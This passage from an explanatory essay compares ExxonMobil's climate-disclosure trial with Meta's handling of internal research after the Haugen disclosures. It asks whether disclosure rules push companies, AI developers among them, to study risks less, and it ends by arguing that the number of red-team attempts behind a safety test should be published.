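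ExxonMobil nevertheless won the best-known trial about its candor on climate change. New York's attorney general had accused it of misleading investors about how it planned for future climate regulation. To predict demand for energy, the company used a "proxy cost" of carbon that rose as high as $80 a ton by 2040 in wealthy countries. It used other, often lower, figures to estimate what emissions would cost particular projects. The state argued that investors would have thought the higher figures applied to both.

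In December 2019, Justice Barry Ostrager ruled that the state had failed to prove any material misstatement. The two sets of figures served different purposes, and the state had produced no investor who testified to being misled. New York's securities law did not require the state to prove an intent to deceive, so the ruling depended on whether ExxonMobil's statements were misleading and whether they mattered to investors. Ostrager added that the case concerned securities fraud and that he was not absolving the company of responsibility for climate change.

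The study and the verdict can both be right because they concern different statements. Supran and his colleagues compared what ExxonMobil told the public about climate science, mostly around the turn of the century, with its scientists' projections. Ostrager compared what the company told investors about carbon costs, mostly in the 2010s, with its internal budgets. ExxonMobil could have misled newspaper readers in 2000 and still described its accounting fairly to shareholders in 2014. Neither the study nor the verdict shows how much of the warming ExxonMobil caused, or how much less oil people would have burned if Raymond had publicly accepted his scientists' findings.

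### Whether companies respond by learning less

An executive who reads about ExxonMobil or Haugen could decide to be more honest. He could also employ fewer researchers, or have a lawyer edit what they write, so that no internal study contradicts the company's public statements.

There is some evidence that this happened at Meta. In September 2025, current and former employees gave Congress documents about the company's research on children in virtual reality, with help from Whistleblower Aid, the group that represented Haugen. According to The Washington Post, Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children and harassment, about six weeks after Haugen's documents became public. The company suggested that researchers could involve lawyers in their work, which might let it keep the results confidential. It also suggested they could describe their findings more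 vaguely and avoid terms such as "illegal" and "not compliant".

Meta answered that the employees had stitched a few examples together into a false narrative. It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety of young people, in the division that makes its virtual-reality products. That many approvals counts against the idea that Meta simply stopped looking, but it doesn't rule out that the company approved harmless studies and refused important ones. The figure would be stronger evidence if Meta had also published how many studies it refused, how many it approved in the years before Haugen's disclosures, and what the researchers were allowed to write down.

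In October 2025, a judge in the District of Columbia ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers to limit or remove findings about harm to teenagers. Meta called the discussions routine and said that nobody had deleted any research.

Haugen's complaints cannot fully explain why Meta avoided bad news. In 2020, before she copied any documents, Meta halted an experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety, according to court filings that became public in 2025. Meta said the study's method was flawed. Whatever its reason for halting the experiment, the company already had other motives for avoiding bad news, including injury suits and embarrassment. Her complaints may have made an existing habit worse. Judge Martínez-Olguín's ruling in the investors' suit probably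 also made it worse, because it increased the risk to executives of discussing Meta's research in public.

An AI company would find it harder to stop studying its models, because it needs to know what they can do to sell them. It could still avoid the tests most likely to produce frightening results, or discuss the results without writing them down. WilmerHale's large investigation of Altman's dismissal, for example, left little on paper because the firm reported its findings orally.

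One reply is that the law can remove this escape by requiring companies to look for problems and report what they find. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires the largest social networks to assess the risks of their services every year, including risks to children and mental health, pay for an independent audit, and give approved researchers access to data. The new American state laws on AI apply a similar idea to safety frameworks and incident reports. Under rules like these, a company that stops its research breaks the law even if it says nothing false.

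The reply is good, but it works only if the law also controls how thoroughly the company must test. Suppose a model helps with a bioweapon in one out of every 1,000 attempts to trick it. A company that makes 50 attempts has a 95% chance of seeing no failures, and it can then truthfully report that it found none. With 5,000 attempts, that chance falls below 1%. California lets each developer choose its own tests, so a company that prefers not to know can stop at 50 attempts. Requiring companies to publish the number of attempts next to the result would at least let readers see how thorough the test was.
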